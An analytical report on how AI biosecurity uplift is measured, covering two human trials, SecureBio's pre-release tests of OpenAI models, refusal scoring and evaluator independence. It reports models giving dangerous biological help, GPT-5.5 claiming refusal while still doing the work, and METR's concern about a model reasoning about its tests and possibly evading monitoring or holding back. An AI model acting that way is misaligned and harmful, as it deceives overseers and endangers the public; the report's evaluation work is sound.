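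The trial was large for a laboratory study, but the tasks proved harder than expected. Active Site had used pilot simulations to plan for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates the team observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

This makes the advice from Los Alamos look incomplete. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted a task that almost nobody could finish without AI, but almost nobody could finish Active Site's task with or without it. The recommended 95% power is also hard to reach when so few people finish. By a standard approximation, detecting a doubling of the odds from a base of 6.6% would take about 550 people in each group, more than seven times as many as Active Site had. Researchers can get more information from the same number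 of people by measuring partial progress or choosing a task of moderate difficulty.

In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). The difference was statistically significant only when Active Site restricted the analysis to the 128 people with near-complete attendance. Among them, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025).

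The restriction widened the gap from about 14 percentage points to 17. According to the published counts, it removed 25 people, only four of whom had succeeded at the task. People who leave early will probably fail whatever tools they have, so including them makes the groups look more alike.

The result for the smaller group is nevertheless weaker evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to receive AI but could then drop out. If struggling participants with AI were more likely to give up than struggling participants without it, the remaining AI users would look better even if AI had taught them nothing. Similar numbers left each group (13 with AI and 12 without), which is somewhat reassuring, but the people who left one group may have differed from those who left the other. The test was also one-sided, meaning that it checked only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would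 give a p-value of about 0.05. Active Site also did not correct for having four secondary outcomes, on the grounds that each concerned a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

Other evidence makes a fairly good case that AI gave people some benefit in growing cells. Among all participants, the AI group reached success about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four. But a headline about this benefit would have misrepresented the trial as a whole. Without pre-registration, a team looking for a positive headline could have led with the 17-point gap and mentioned the core sequence later.

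Active Site also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses each task's result to refine the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in skill between people. From this model, Active Site estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This is a sensible use of sparse data, but Active Site adopted it only after the completion rates proved so low, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

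The Bayesian upper limit of 2.62 happens to match the upper limit for the main outcome, but it applies only to one typical task. Gains on single tasks can compound. Someone who is 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks is about 2.7 times as likely to complete them all. The data showed no sign of such compounding, as the model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

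AI seems to have helped most with getting started. Active Site divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people who are ahead at one step tend to be ahead at the next. In the DNA task, AI users requested their first materials sooner but were no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

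### How the computer trial worked

The trial by Scale AI and SecureBio also used models from 2025, but none of its tasks involved laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices and tested them on eight sets of problems. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them completed one long computing task, which they were randomly assigned to do with or without AI.

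AI users could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence every 30 minutes.

The design gives much more information per person than the laboratory trial, because someone can answer dozens of questions in the time it takes to grow cells. Having the same ten people work both with and without AI also removes much of the effect of differences in their ability. But six of the eight comparisons therefore depend on those ten people. Most of them were staff working in person, and some participants in the study had previously evaluated language models or practised writing prompts. Other novices might get less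 out of the same tools.

Participants with AI outscored those without it on seven of the eight problem sets. They scored 41.3% on a test about practical work with human pathogens, compared with 10.4% for those without AI, and 27.7% on the strictly scored Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question on these tests, at least three times as long as the experts. This shows that novices with AI can score higher than experts who have much less time. How the two would compare under the same time limit is unknown.

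The exception was long-form virology, a multi-step design exercise and the longest task in the study. People without AI averaged 58.2% and people with it 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made little difference because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so participants could read it instead of searching for the information. This explanation is plausible and fits the laboratory trial, where AI was most useful at the start, but they did not test it. Only about 15 people attempted the exercise, so this null result is as hard to interpret as the one from RAND.

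The exercise's instructions for participants also accidentally left out a required section, which accounted for three of the ten scoring criteria in the last part, so the researchers scored people on the other seven. Two of the four models that attempted the exercise on their own refused most or all of its prompts, and each refusal scored zero. These problems distort the comparison between people and models more than the comparison between the two groups of people, who had the same instructions.

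### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The study's summary states that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The results section calls this an odds-ratio interval and reports that accuracy rose from approximately 5% to over 17%, so 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not accuracies.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability: 0.219 / 1.219 is about 18%, which fits "over 17%" after allowing for rounding. Accuracy rose to roughly three and a half times its original level, or by about 12 correct answers per hundred. A 4.16-fold increase in accuracy itself would have brought it to nearly 21%.

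The error is small here because both percentages are low, but it grows quickly as they rise. If people without AI had been right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant an accuracy of 81% with AI, only 1.6 times as high. Readers who compare "4.16 times" with a risk ratio from another trial are comparing different quantities. The mistake has already spread to the threshold framework's table of earlier studies, which lists the result as a 4.16-fold uplift in accuracy.

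### Why the two results are compatible

The trials differ most in what participants had to do with the AI's answer. On a multiple-choice test they could copy it, but in the laboratory they also had to ask the right question and carry out the answer by hand. The best model working alone scored higher than AI-assisted novices on most of the tests that allowed a comparison, including 49.2% against 25.3% on a test of molecular biology. Much of the uplift measured on these tests may therefore reflect how often people passed on a model's correct answers.

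The two trials also had very different standards for success. Participants in the computer trial got credit for each correct answer. On the laboratory trial's main outcome, participants succeeded only if they finished three separate tasks, each of which took several steps, so someone who learned a great deal but completed only two tasks counted as a failure.

Differences between the models explain less of the gap. Both trials used models of roughly the same generation, and Active Site's participants had access to newer ones in the final weeks. Their versions also lacked safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the weaker result.

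Active Site's result is also imprecise, which matters more. As an odds ratio, its main result is about 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.2 to 3.0. The computer trial's interval starts at 2.63, so the two overlap slightly even though the headline results differ in direction. A trial with nine successes that finds no significant difference cannot contradict a large effect on a different kind of task. A fair comparison is between the computer trial's accuracy ratio of about 3.5 and Active Site's estimate of 1.4 for a typical laboratory task. On these figures, AI appears to help in both settings, but the evidence is much more certain, and the effect probably larger, for work at a computer.

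*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a further reason for caution, since it points out that research communities use the word "uplift" differently. In research on human performance it means any measurable improvement, while in safety research it usually concerns whether the improvement creates or increases a risk. Zhang and colleagues have strong evidence of measurable improvement, but they go further and suggest that AI may be lowering the barriers of expertise and tacit technical knowledge that have held back biological weapons. They acknowledge that how their results carry over to a physical laboratory is an urgent open question, and Active Site's trial is the better evidence on that point.

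Neither trial establishes how uplift varies with experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells. But nearly all its participants were beginners, so the trial could not show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

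### What each team disclosed

| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, in two separate groups | 57, of whom 10 worked both with and without AI |
| Main result | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Pre-registration | Main outcome registered before the start | None mentioned in the methods section |
| Blinding | Assessors did not know who had AI | Data collectors could not see most of the answer keys |
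| Openly available | Success rates, analysis plan and analysis code | Average scores and short descriptions of the tests |
| Restricted or unlisted | Individual records not listed as available | Questions and answers of the private benchmarks |

A sceptic can check much of the laboratory trial by using the published counts to recalculate the main result, try another statistical test or count the dropouts who had succeeded. The public code shows how the team built its Bayesian model, but rerunning the model requires each participant's results, and the data availability statement lists only the pre-registration and the analysis plan.

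The computer trial is harder for outsiders to check. Zhang and colleagues describe at length the statistical methods they used to analyse participants' behaviour, but their methods section does not specify the model that produced 4.16. An outsider can recognise the figure as an odds ratio but cannot test whether it depends on how the team adjusted for differences between people and questions. Most of the questions are private for good reasons, but anonymous records of which participant answered which question correctly, and with what tools, would let others repeat the calculation without revealing any biology.

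According to the study's summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards, but the published tables show that this figure is poor evidence of how well safeguards work. It counts everyone whose written comments gave no indication of difficulty, including anyone who struggled but did not mention it. The percentages reported with it also fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so the unit may be one person's work on one set of problems. The same analysis, which relied partly on language models to classify comments, recorded AI refusals for 22% of the control condition, where people had no AI, and 25% of the condition with AI. Unless people were recalling refusals from their other tasks, the classification was very noisy.

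The two trials also shared some people. Jasper Götting of SecureBio co-authored the computer study and sat on the committee that decided which participants met Active Site's attendance standard. Scale AI helped with Active Site's operations. The overlap is no reason to suspect bias, because the committee did not know who had AI, but it does mean that the trials were not the work of two entirely separate groups.

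### Deciding in advance how much uplift matters

Pre-registration fixes what a team will measure, but not how large an effect should cause concern. The threshold framework, written mostly by current and former Amazon staff with colleagues from Nemesys Insights, proposes deciding that in advance too. It counts uplift as "material" only if AI improves some measure by at least 10% of that measure's range and the improvement is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions must hold for plans people write with AI from the start and for plans they write without AI and later revise with it.

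The team applied the rule to an unnamed model before its release. In the biological part of the study, 139 people with some college biology wrote plans for a hypothetical attack. AI was available to 49 of them from the start and never to another 45. The remaining 45 worked without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI. They rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the AI-assisted plans, but the biological plans did not meet the rule for material uplift. Of the four weapon types in the study, only the radiological plans met it.

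A fixed rule prevents a developer from moving the threshold after seeing an unwelcome result, but this one makes uplift hard to establish. If the correction covers all 29 or so measures that the published scoring scheme implies for biology, each would need a p-value below about 0.0017. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends leniency instead.

Large relative changes can also fall short of the 10% requirement. Technical experts gave the average AI-assisted biological plan about a 7% chance of being carried out as intended. When chances are this low, a rise from 5% to 10% would double the chance of success but still not meet the requirement.

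The comparison for revised plans could instead overstate the benefit of AI. No group revised its plans on the second day without AI, so any improvement could have come from the extra four hours of work. A control group for the second day would fix this. An outside reader might also want someone other than the developer to choose the threshold, since a developer setting it in advance may already have a fair idea of what its model can do.

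The threshold framework also does not give the model's age, so its result cannot show how uplift has changed since the two February trials, which used systems from 2025. The unexplained dip in the uplift results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, does not settle this either. Active Site warns that its results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them are likely to improve.

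## SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release

A laboratory trial takes months, so its results usually arrive after the developer has released the model. An evaluator who wants to inform the decision to release has to work much faster. In 2026 SecureBio tested two OpenAI models before release and published its own account of each test. It has also published its principles for such work, so readers can compare what it promises with what they can check.

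### What SecureBio tested

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. OpenAI's content filter was off, but the model still had its refusal training. SecureBio ran four knowledge benchmarks on the newer checkpoint: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (common laboratory methods), the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse) and World-Class Bio (96 open-ended questions about things that only a handful of specialists know).

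Two other benchmarks tested the model as an agent. ABC-Bench has three tasks that combine biology with programming, and ABLE has nine that follow a protein-design project from the first plan to the final selection. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol more extensively than GPT-5.5. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the team had access to several checkpoints, including the launch candidate and a helpful-only version of it. SecureBio also added a benchmark, ReproBAIT, in which an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. After OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, SecureBio published a short summary and a separate full report with the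 methods and all the scores.

The table combines SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 with the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The system card gives SecureBio's scores to one decimal place but without margins of error.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Refused by GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None | 53.5% |
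| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of the four benchmarks, the exception being the one on human pathogens. Some of these leads are small. On the virology test, its lead over the GPT-5.5 checkpoint was about five questions out of 322. The error margins in the table again cover only the variation between runs. World-Class Bio has only 96 questions, so the choice of questions could add about five points of uncertainty if graders mark each answer simply right or wrong. This added uncertainty matters less when comparing two models that answered the same questions.

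SecureBio also reports that both models outscored all the human experts. According to a figure caption in the GPT-5.5 report, one expert did better than the model on World-Class Bio, but that expert answered only two questions. This exception means little, but it shows that some individual expert scores are based on very few questions.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5.5 has two different scores on World-Class Bio. SecureBio's April report gave it 53.2%, but OpenAI's card gives it 59.7%. The card and SecureBio's own summary both put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, but measured from the April score, the improvement would be 15 points. Leaving out the questions that GPT-5.5 refused would raise its April score only to about 56%, so refusals cannot explain the whole difference. The later figure may describe the released model instead of the checkpoint, or SecureBio may have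 changed the settings. OpenAI notes that its comparison values for older models come from recent versions and "may vary slightly", but 6.5 points is a large change when the claimed improvement is about nine.

Both scores for GPT-5.5 may still be correct. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts the prompts, tools, settings and safeguards as part of the system under test, so the scores may come from different systems that are both called GPT-5.5. A reader who wants to measure how fast models are improving needs to know which two systems to compare.

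In one of the conversations, the newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint received a research aim and a list of samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real but still unpublished study. The model could not have memorised that study, so the match is better evidence of reasoning than most benchmark scores. But it is a single case, and whoever judged the match already knew which experiments the study had used. On another occasion, the model misread a paper and kept defending its mistake until one of the scientists pointed it out. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". The team made this judgement partly because it had not systematically tested whether the safeguards could withstand a determined user.

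### How refusals distort a score

When a model refuses some questions, neither its raw score nor its refusal-corrected score reliably measures what it can do. The raw score counts each refusal as a failure. The refusal-corrected score is the percentage of correct answers among the questions the model didn't refuse.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 40 of which look hazardous. A model knows the answers to 42 of the 60 innocuous questions and 12 of the 40 hazardous ones, so its true ability is 54%. It refuses 30 of the hazardous questions and gets 3 of the other 10 right. Its raw score is (42 + 3)/100 = 45%, which is too low. Excluding the refusals gives a corrected score of 45/70, or about 64%, which is too high because the model refused mostly difficult questions. If the hazardous questions had been the easier ones, the corrected score would have been too low. An outsider who sees only 45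 right answers and 30 refusals can conclude that the model's ability is between 45% and 75%.

Correcting scores for refusals can change which model ranks first. On World-Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 refused far fewer. GPT-5.4's corrected score of 57.2% implies a raw score of about 48%. If GPT-5.5's 53.2% is a raw score, it led GPT-5.4 by about five points before correction and trailed it by about one point afterwards. The stated margin of one point for GPT-5.4 describes neither comparison well, because the uncertainty about the refused questions is much larger.

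The corrected score means little when a model has answered very few questions. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but it had answered fewer than one in ten questions. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign in its charts. On the molecular biology test, it ranked GPT-5.5 first among models that had answered more than half of the questions, which excluded Opus 4. That cut-off is reasonable, but the correction could still greatly raise the score of a model that refuses 45% of a test.

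OpenAI handles the problem differently in one of its own tests, a set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge. It reports both the raw score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. GPT-5.4's raw score was 65% and its adjusted score was 83.8%, so only the adjusted score passed the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of high capability. The adjusted score exaggerates what the model knows, but it is the right one for a developer who wants to avoid overlooking a dangerous capability. It is less useful for comparing models, because more refusals can raise it.

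All three methods assume that a refusal contains no useful answer. SecureBio found that this was often false for GPT-5.5. On a DNA-screening task, the model wholly or partly refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On several ABLE tasks, it declined, offered a safer alternative, and then did work that met the original task's criteria. On one of these tasks, it made a refusal statement in every run but still earned a raw score above zero. The task had no corrected score because SecureBio's method excludes any run with a refusal statement.

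This finding also matters for safety because someone who counted only refusal statements would have overestimated how much the model withheld. SecureBio could notice the problem because it scored what the model submitted as well as whether it had declined.

### What the helpful-only version added

Testing a helpful-only model removes much of this guesswork. The clearest case in the GPT-5.6 Sol tests was again a DNA-screening task, which the launch candidate refused outright. The helpful-only version succeeded on a large majority of attempts and achieved the best result SecureBio had recorded, though it used a known approach that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it could have reported the refusal but not this capability.

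The refusal indicates what an ordinary user would get, while the helpful-only result indicates what someone might get after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. The second result therefore also indicates how much depends on those safeguards.

Removing refusals made much less difference on ReproBAIT, where GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on average 82% of the original tools' published performance and the helpful-only version recovered 85%. This may be because the model seldom treats rebuilding a published tool as hazardous. The helpful-only version also let SecureBio's scientists have conversations that had been difficult with GPT-5.5, which refused so often in two of the experts' own fields of virology that they could not establish how much it knew. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. No comparison group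 worked without the model, so this too was an expert opinion and not a measurement of uplift.

Even a helpful-only model may not show everything it can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, observed that the model reasoned a good deal about its test environment. METR, which was studying misbehaviour rather than biology, argued that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A biological evaluator would face a similar difficulty if it suspected a model of holding back.

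Readers also rely on OpenAI's word for which model SecureBio tested, as SecureBio itself did. SecureBio writes that the checkpoint "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". In August, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name, while the July version stayed in use in Codex, its coding product, and in another product, Work. SecureBio's scores do not apply to the August version or any later one.

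### The same findings in OpenAI's model report

OpenAI's card has a short section on SecureBio's work. It reports the most uncomfortable conclusion, that GPT-5.6 could provide substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. SecureBio's own summary uses the milder word "meaningful". The card also includes the helpful-only version's record on the DNA-screening task.

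The card is weaker on the numbers. It gives margins of error for the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity results but none for SecureBio's. It attributes the highest scores to "either GPT-5.6 Sol or its railfree version" without identifying which version earned which score. For ReproBAIT, it compares 85% for the helpful-only version with 82% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio's summary gives 82% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no higher than GPT-5.5's score.

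Not all the omissions favour OpenAI. The section leaves out the launch candidate's refusal of the DNA-screening task, which would have reflected well on the company. It also leaves out SecureBio's finding that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts in a test of its safeguards. SecureBio ran that test after the limited release in June, so the result may have come too late to include in the card, which OpenAI published on July 9.

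The card is least clear about what SecureBio's findings changed. OpenAI rated the model "High" in biology, its level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It based this rating on four of its own tests, and the model exceeded the thresholds on three of them. The next level, "Critical", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI ruled out "Critical" because the model fell below the thresholds on all three tests of biological design.

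SecureBio's finding was about uplift to experts, so it is more relevant to the Critical level than to the High level. OpenAI mentions external testing as part of the evidence but sets no threshold for it, so readers cannot tell what findings from SecureBio would have changed OpenAI's decision.

One of OpenAI's four tests for the High level also uses questions from SecureBio. OpenAI ran this set of 350 virology questions itself and reported 55.5%, close to the 53.5% SecureBio obtained on its own version. The agreement suggests that neither organisation made a large error in running the test. Both organisations took the questions and answers from the same source, so comparing their scores cannot reveal mistakes in that material.

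### BioTIER: what a model should refuse and an evaluator should withhold

The 66% figure comes from BioTIER, a benchmark for safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts by 15 experts with doctorates, who approved each prompt by consensus over three rounds. The prompts fall into three sets:

- 249 concern the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone.
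- 149 concern dual-use research, where a model should refuse the general public but help verified researchers.
- 144 concern harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary, and a model should always answer them.

A good model therefore has to refuse dangerous prompts and answer harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first two sets but be useless to biologists. Among 52 models from ten developers, refusal rates on the first two sets combined ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, while nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless prompts. Every model that anyone can download refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio points out that strong safeguards on closed models offer limited protection if people can freely download an almost equally capable model without them.

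GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts, well below the 90% or more that the best models achieve. SecureBio does not specify in its summary whether "high-risk" means only the first set of prompts or the first two. The model failed to refuse about 85 prompts if it means only the first set, and about 135 if it means both.

A refusal rate is also only a rough guide to harm. A model may answer a dangerous prompt vaguely, or refuse it and then supply useful details, as GPT-5.5 did in other tests. SecureBio plans to add scores for the quality of answers. The results can go out of date quickly. SecureBio found that, over about three months, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, while those of GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell. Developers can change filters without changing a model's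 name, so reports of safeguard tests need to give the test date as well as the model version.

SecureBio also uses BioTIER to decide what to withhold from its own reports, according to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It withholds material that falls within the set models should refuse, as well as material that consultation with academics, civil society and governments indicates is hazardous. Using one standard for both purposes is sensible because an evaluator should not publish information that a model should not give to the public. A list written in advance also makes it harder for an evaluator to withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous.

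However, most readers cannot check whether a redaction meets this standard, because SecureBio releases BioTIER only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. The phrase "and/or consultation" also allows decisions that the list does not settle. Some discretion is unavoidable, since 398 prompts cannot cover everything a model might produce. Readers would understand more if each redaction were labeled as based on the list or on consultation.

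### Which of SecureBio's commitments readers can verify

SecureBio's principles build on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio belongs to the Forum, an industry group, and helped develop the standard by which it is judging itself. It published the principles after the GPT-5.5 report, so comparing the report with them is useful but does not fairly test compliance with every clause.

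SecureBio promises to request models without filters or safety training, to disclose which configurations it received, and to report when its access was inadequate. Readers can check most of what it promises to disclose. The GPT-5.5 report gives the dates, the number of checkpoints and the state of the filter, and acknowledges that refusals made some results inconclusive. The promise to request a helpful-only model, meaning one without safety training, is harder to check because readers cannot tell from the report whether OpenAI declined to provide one or SecureBio never asked. Only a developer's refusal would be evidence that the developer restricted the evaluation.

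**Funding.** SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money. It refuses any payment that depends on the results and promises to disclose in every public report whether it was funded. The main text of the GPT-5.5 report has no such disclosure. In the GPT-5.6 Sol summary, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity but doesn't mention funding, and it refers readers to the full report for details. Every summary should include a sentence on funding, because many people will read only the summary.

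**Control of the analysis.** SecureBio says that it chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and the text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full capability, but SecureBio made the final decisions. Such advice is useful because a developer knows its own model best, and good advice should raise the measured capability. Outsiders cannot observe these discussions, but SecureBio did publish findings that OpenAI might have preferred to avoid, including the 66% refusal rate and the useful content in GPT-5.5's supposed refusals. Their publication shows that OpenAI did not have full control over the analysis, but it could still have had some.

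**Methods and results.** Under the principles, reports should give the tests, software, tools, settings and scores, and SecureBio will in future identify which benchmarks are private, shared or public. The GPT-5.5 report does well here, since it gives the number of runs and the model's reasoning setting and explains how SecureBio scored refusals. Readers can check whether a report includes these items even if they can't repeat the test.

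**Redaction.** OpenAI sees a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. SecureBio says that a developer has no authority to remove unfavourable results, and that it will indicate whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. A good reason to allow some redaction is that developers can then share technical details with evaluators in confidence, which METR considers valuable. In the GPT-5.5 report, a bracketed label replaces the dual-use objective of one task, and the surrounding argument still makes sense. If a deletion leaves no mark, readers have only SecureBio's statement to rely on.

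**Holdout sets.** SecureBio withholds some test items from all outside organisations and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the items it shares. If a developer had trained on the shared items, its model should do noticeably better on them. SecureBio also puts unique pieces of text, called "canary strings", in its tests to help it find leaked copies. Readers cannot verify any of this from the published scores, but SecureBio could publish the difference in scores between the two sets without revealing any questions.

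Such a comparison would detect only large effects. If a holdout set had 50 questions and the shared set about 270, their scores would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Running a test through a developer's systems also exposes the questions to that developer, even if the evaluator keeps the answers. SecureBio therefore forbids companies to train on its tests and withholds the answers to those it runs privately. It does not appear to have withheld the answers to the virology questions that OpenAI ran and scored itself, since OpenAI needed some way to score the model's responses.

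SecureBio promises to correct errors, publish changes of opinion and keep a dated log of changes to its principles. The two World-Class Bio scores for GPT-5.5 show why this is useful. Both scores may be correct, but a dated note linking them would let readers compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol without guessing.

**Separate publication.** SecureBio's commitment to publish separately is the easiest to confirm, since it has published its own accounts of both models. Without them, nobody could see that the ReproBAIT improvement in OpenAI's card depends on the choice of model version. But SecureBio commits to publishing only where it considers disclosure appropriate. If it decided that an entire assessment was too sensitive, the public might never learn of it.

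### How independent an invited evaluator can be

SecureBio's rules against payment for favourable results and against outside control address direct pressure, but they do less about its need to be invited back. A developer that dislikes a report can give early access to another evaluator next time, without censoring anything. NPR described a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and AI companies in the absence of uniform rules, and SecureBio, in its own summary, looks forward to "further engagement" with developers. An organisation that exists to find biological risks in new models has good reason to want early access, even if it takes no money.

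*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure. It also objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These criticisms of the standard are not evidence that SecureBio has any of these conflicts. SecureBio has its own conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose its funding and other relevant conflicts. Still, following AEF-1 does not by itself show that an evaluator has no such ties.

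AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a later open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for more where evaluators are embedded in AI companies. It calls for them to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, and for companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named SecureBio as one of the organisations Anthropic was working with and set out the company's own conditions, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Working with more than one developer should make SecureBio less dependent on OpenAI, but perhaps not on the industry as a whole.

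Changing who pays would help with part of the problem. In July 2025 Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. Kalkar and colleagues also examine how to separate who pays from who evaluates, including how to collect and distribute the funds. A common fund would stop a company from rewarding a particular evaluator with money, but the company could still choose which evaluators get access. The Frontier Model Forum is also an association of the developers being assessed.

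Another concern is that SecureBio writes the questions, keeps the answers, runs the models and interprets the scores, and its BioTIER list is used to help decide what the public may read. Outsiders therefore have difficulty checking much of the assessment, as they do with the virology test's answer key. SecureBio also has an interest in its benchmarks being seen as important, so it could overstate their relevance. It could also soften its conclusions to secure future access. Nothing in the two reports shows that it has done either, and its caution about inconclusive results is evidence against overstatement.

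*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that rotating evaluators can reduce the bias that comes from familiarity and the risk that a company captures its evaluator. But SecureBio can compare GPT-5.6 Sol with many earlier models because it has given them the same private biology tests, and a replacement would have no such record. Keeping SecureBio and adding a second evaluator with its own questions would preserve that record. If the two disagreed about a model, they could examine each other's restricted questions and publish the reasons for the disagreement but not the questions.

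## Evidence that stays confidential: hired experts and government institutes

SecureBio published its own accounts of two OpenAI models, so readers could compare them with OpenAI's. Much other testing is never published this way. Developers hire individual specialists under contracts that limit what they may say, and government institutes give companies and security agencies findings that the public does not see. The public gets an interview or a summary, and how far to trust it depends partly on why the rest is missing.

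### What a hired expert could tell the public

In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He later told The New York Times that the chatbot had described how to carry out an attack and answered questions he had not thought to ask. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of the Times's April article, adds that the company introduced some safeguards after his tests but that he considered them insufficient.

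Relman did not name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker, which is a commercial restriction. He also asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name, which is an information hazard, or certain other details, because he feared inspiring an attack. A product's name can be hazardous too, which is why the model in the B3 benchmark is anonymous. But Relman did not give that reason for withholding the chatbot's name, and the same article names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as the sources of other alarming answers.

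The two gaps have different remedies. The company could release Relman from his agreement at any time, or could have written it to expire once the product was fixed. No waiver can make hazardous details safe to publish, but an independent specialist could examine them and publish an attestation. If an expert says only that something is "confidential", readers can't tell which remedy to ask for.

A reader can reasonably conclude from Relman's account that at least one chatbot gave a well-qualified specialist answers that alarmed him, and that its developer responded by changing the product. The account does not show whether the answers were accurate, how many attempts they took, whether a novice would have obtained them, or what the released version would do. Because the maker is unnamed, no other tester can try the same product and no company is held accountable for it. Anthropic, Google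 and OpenAI all commented for the article, but none addressed Relman's case, and his client may have been another company.

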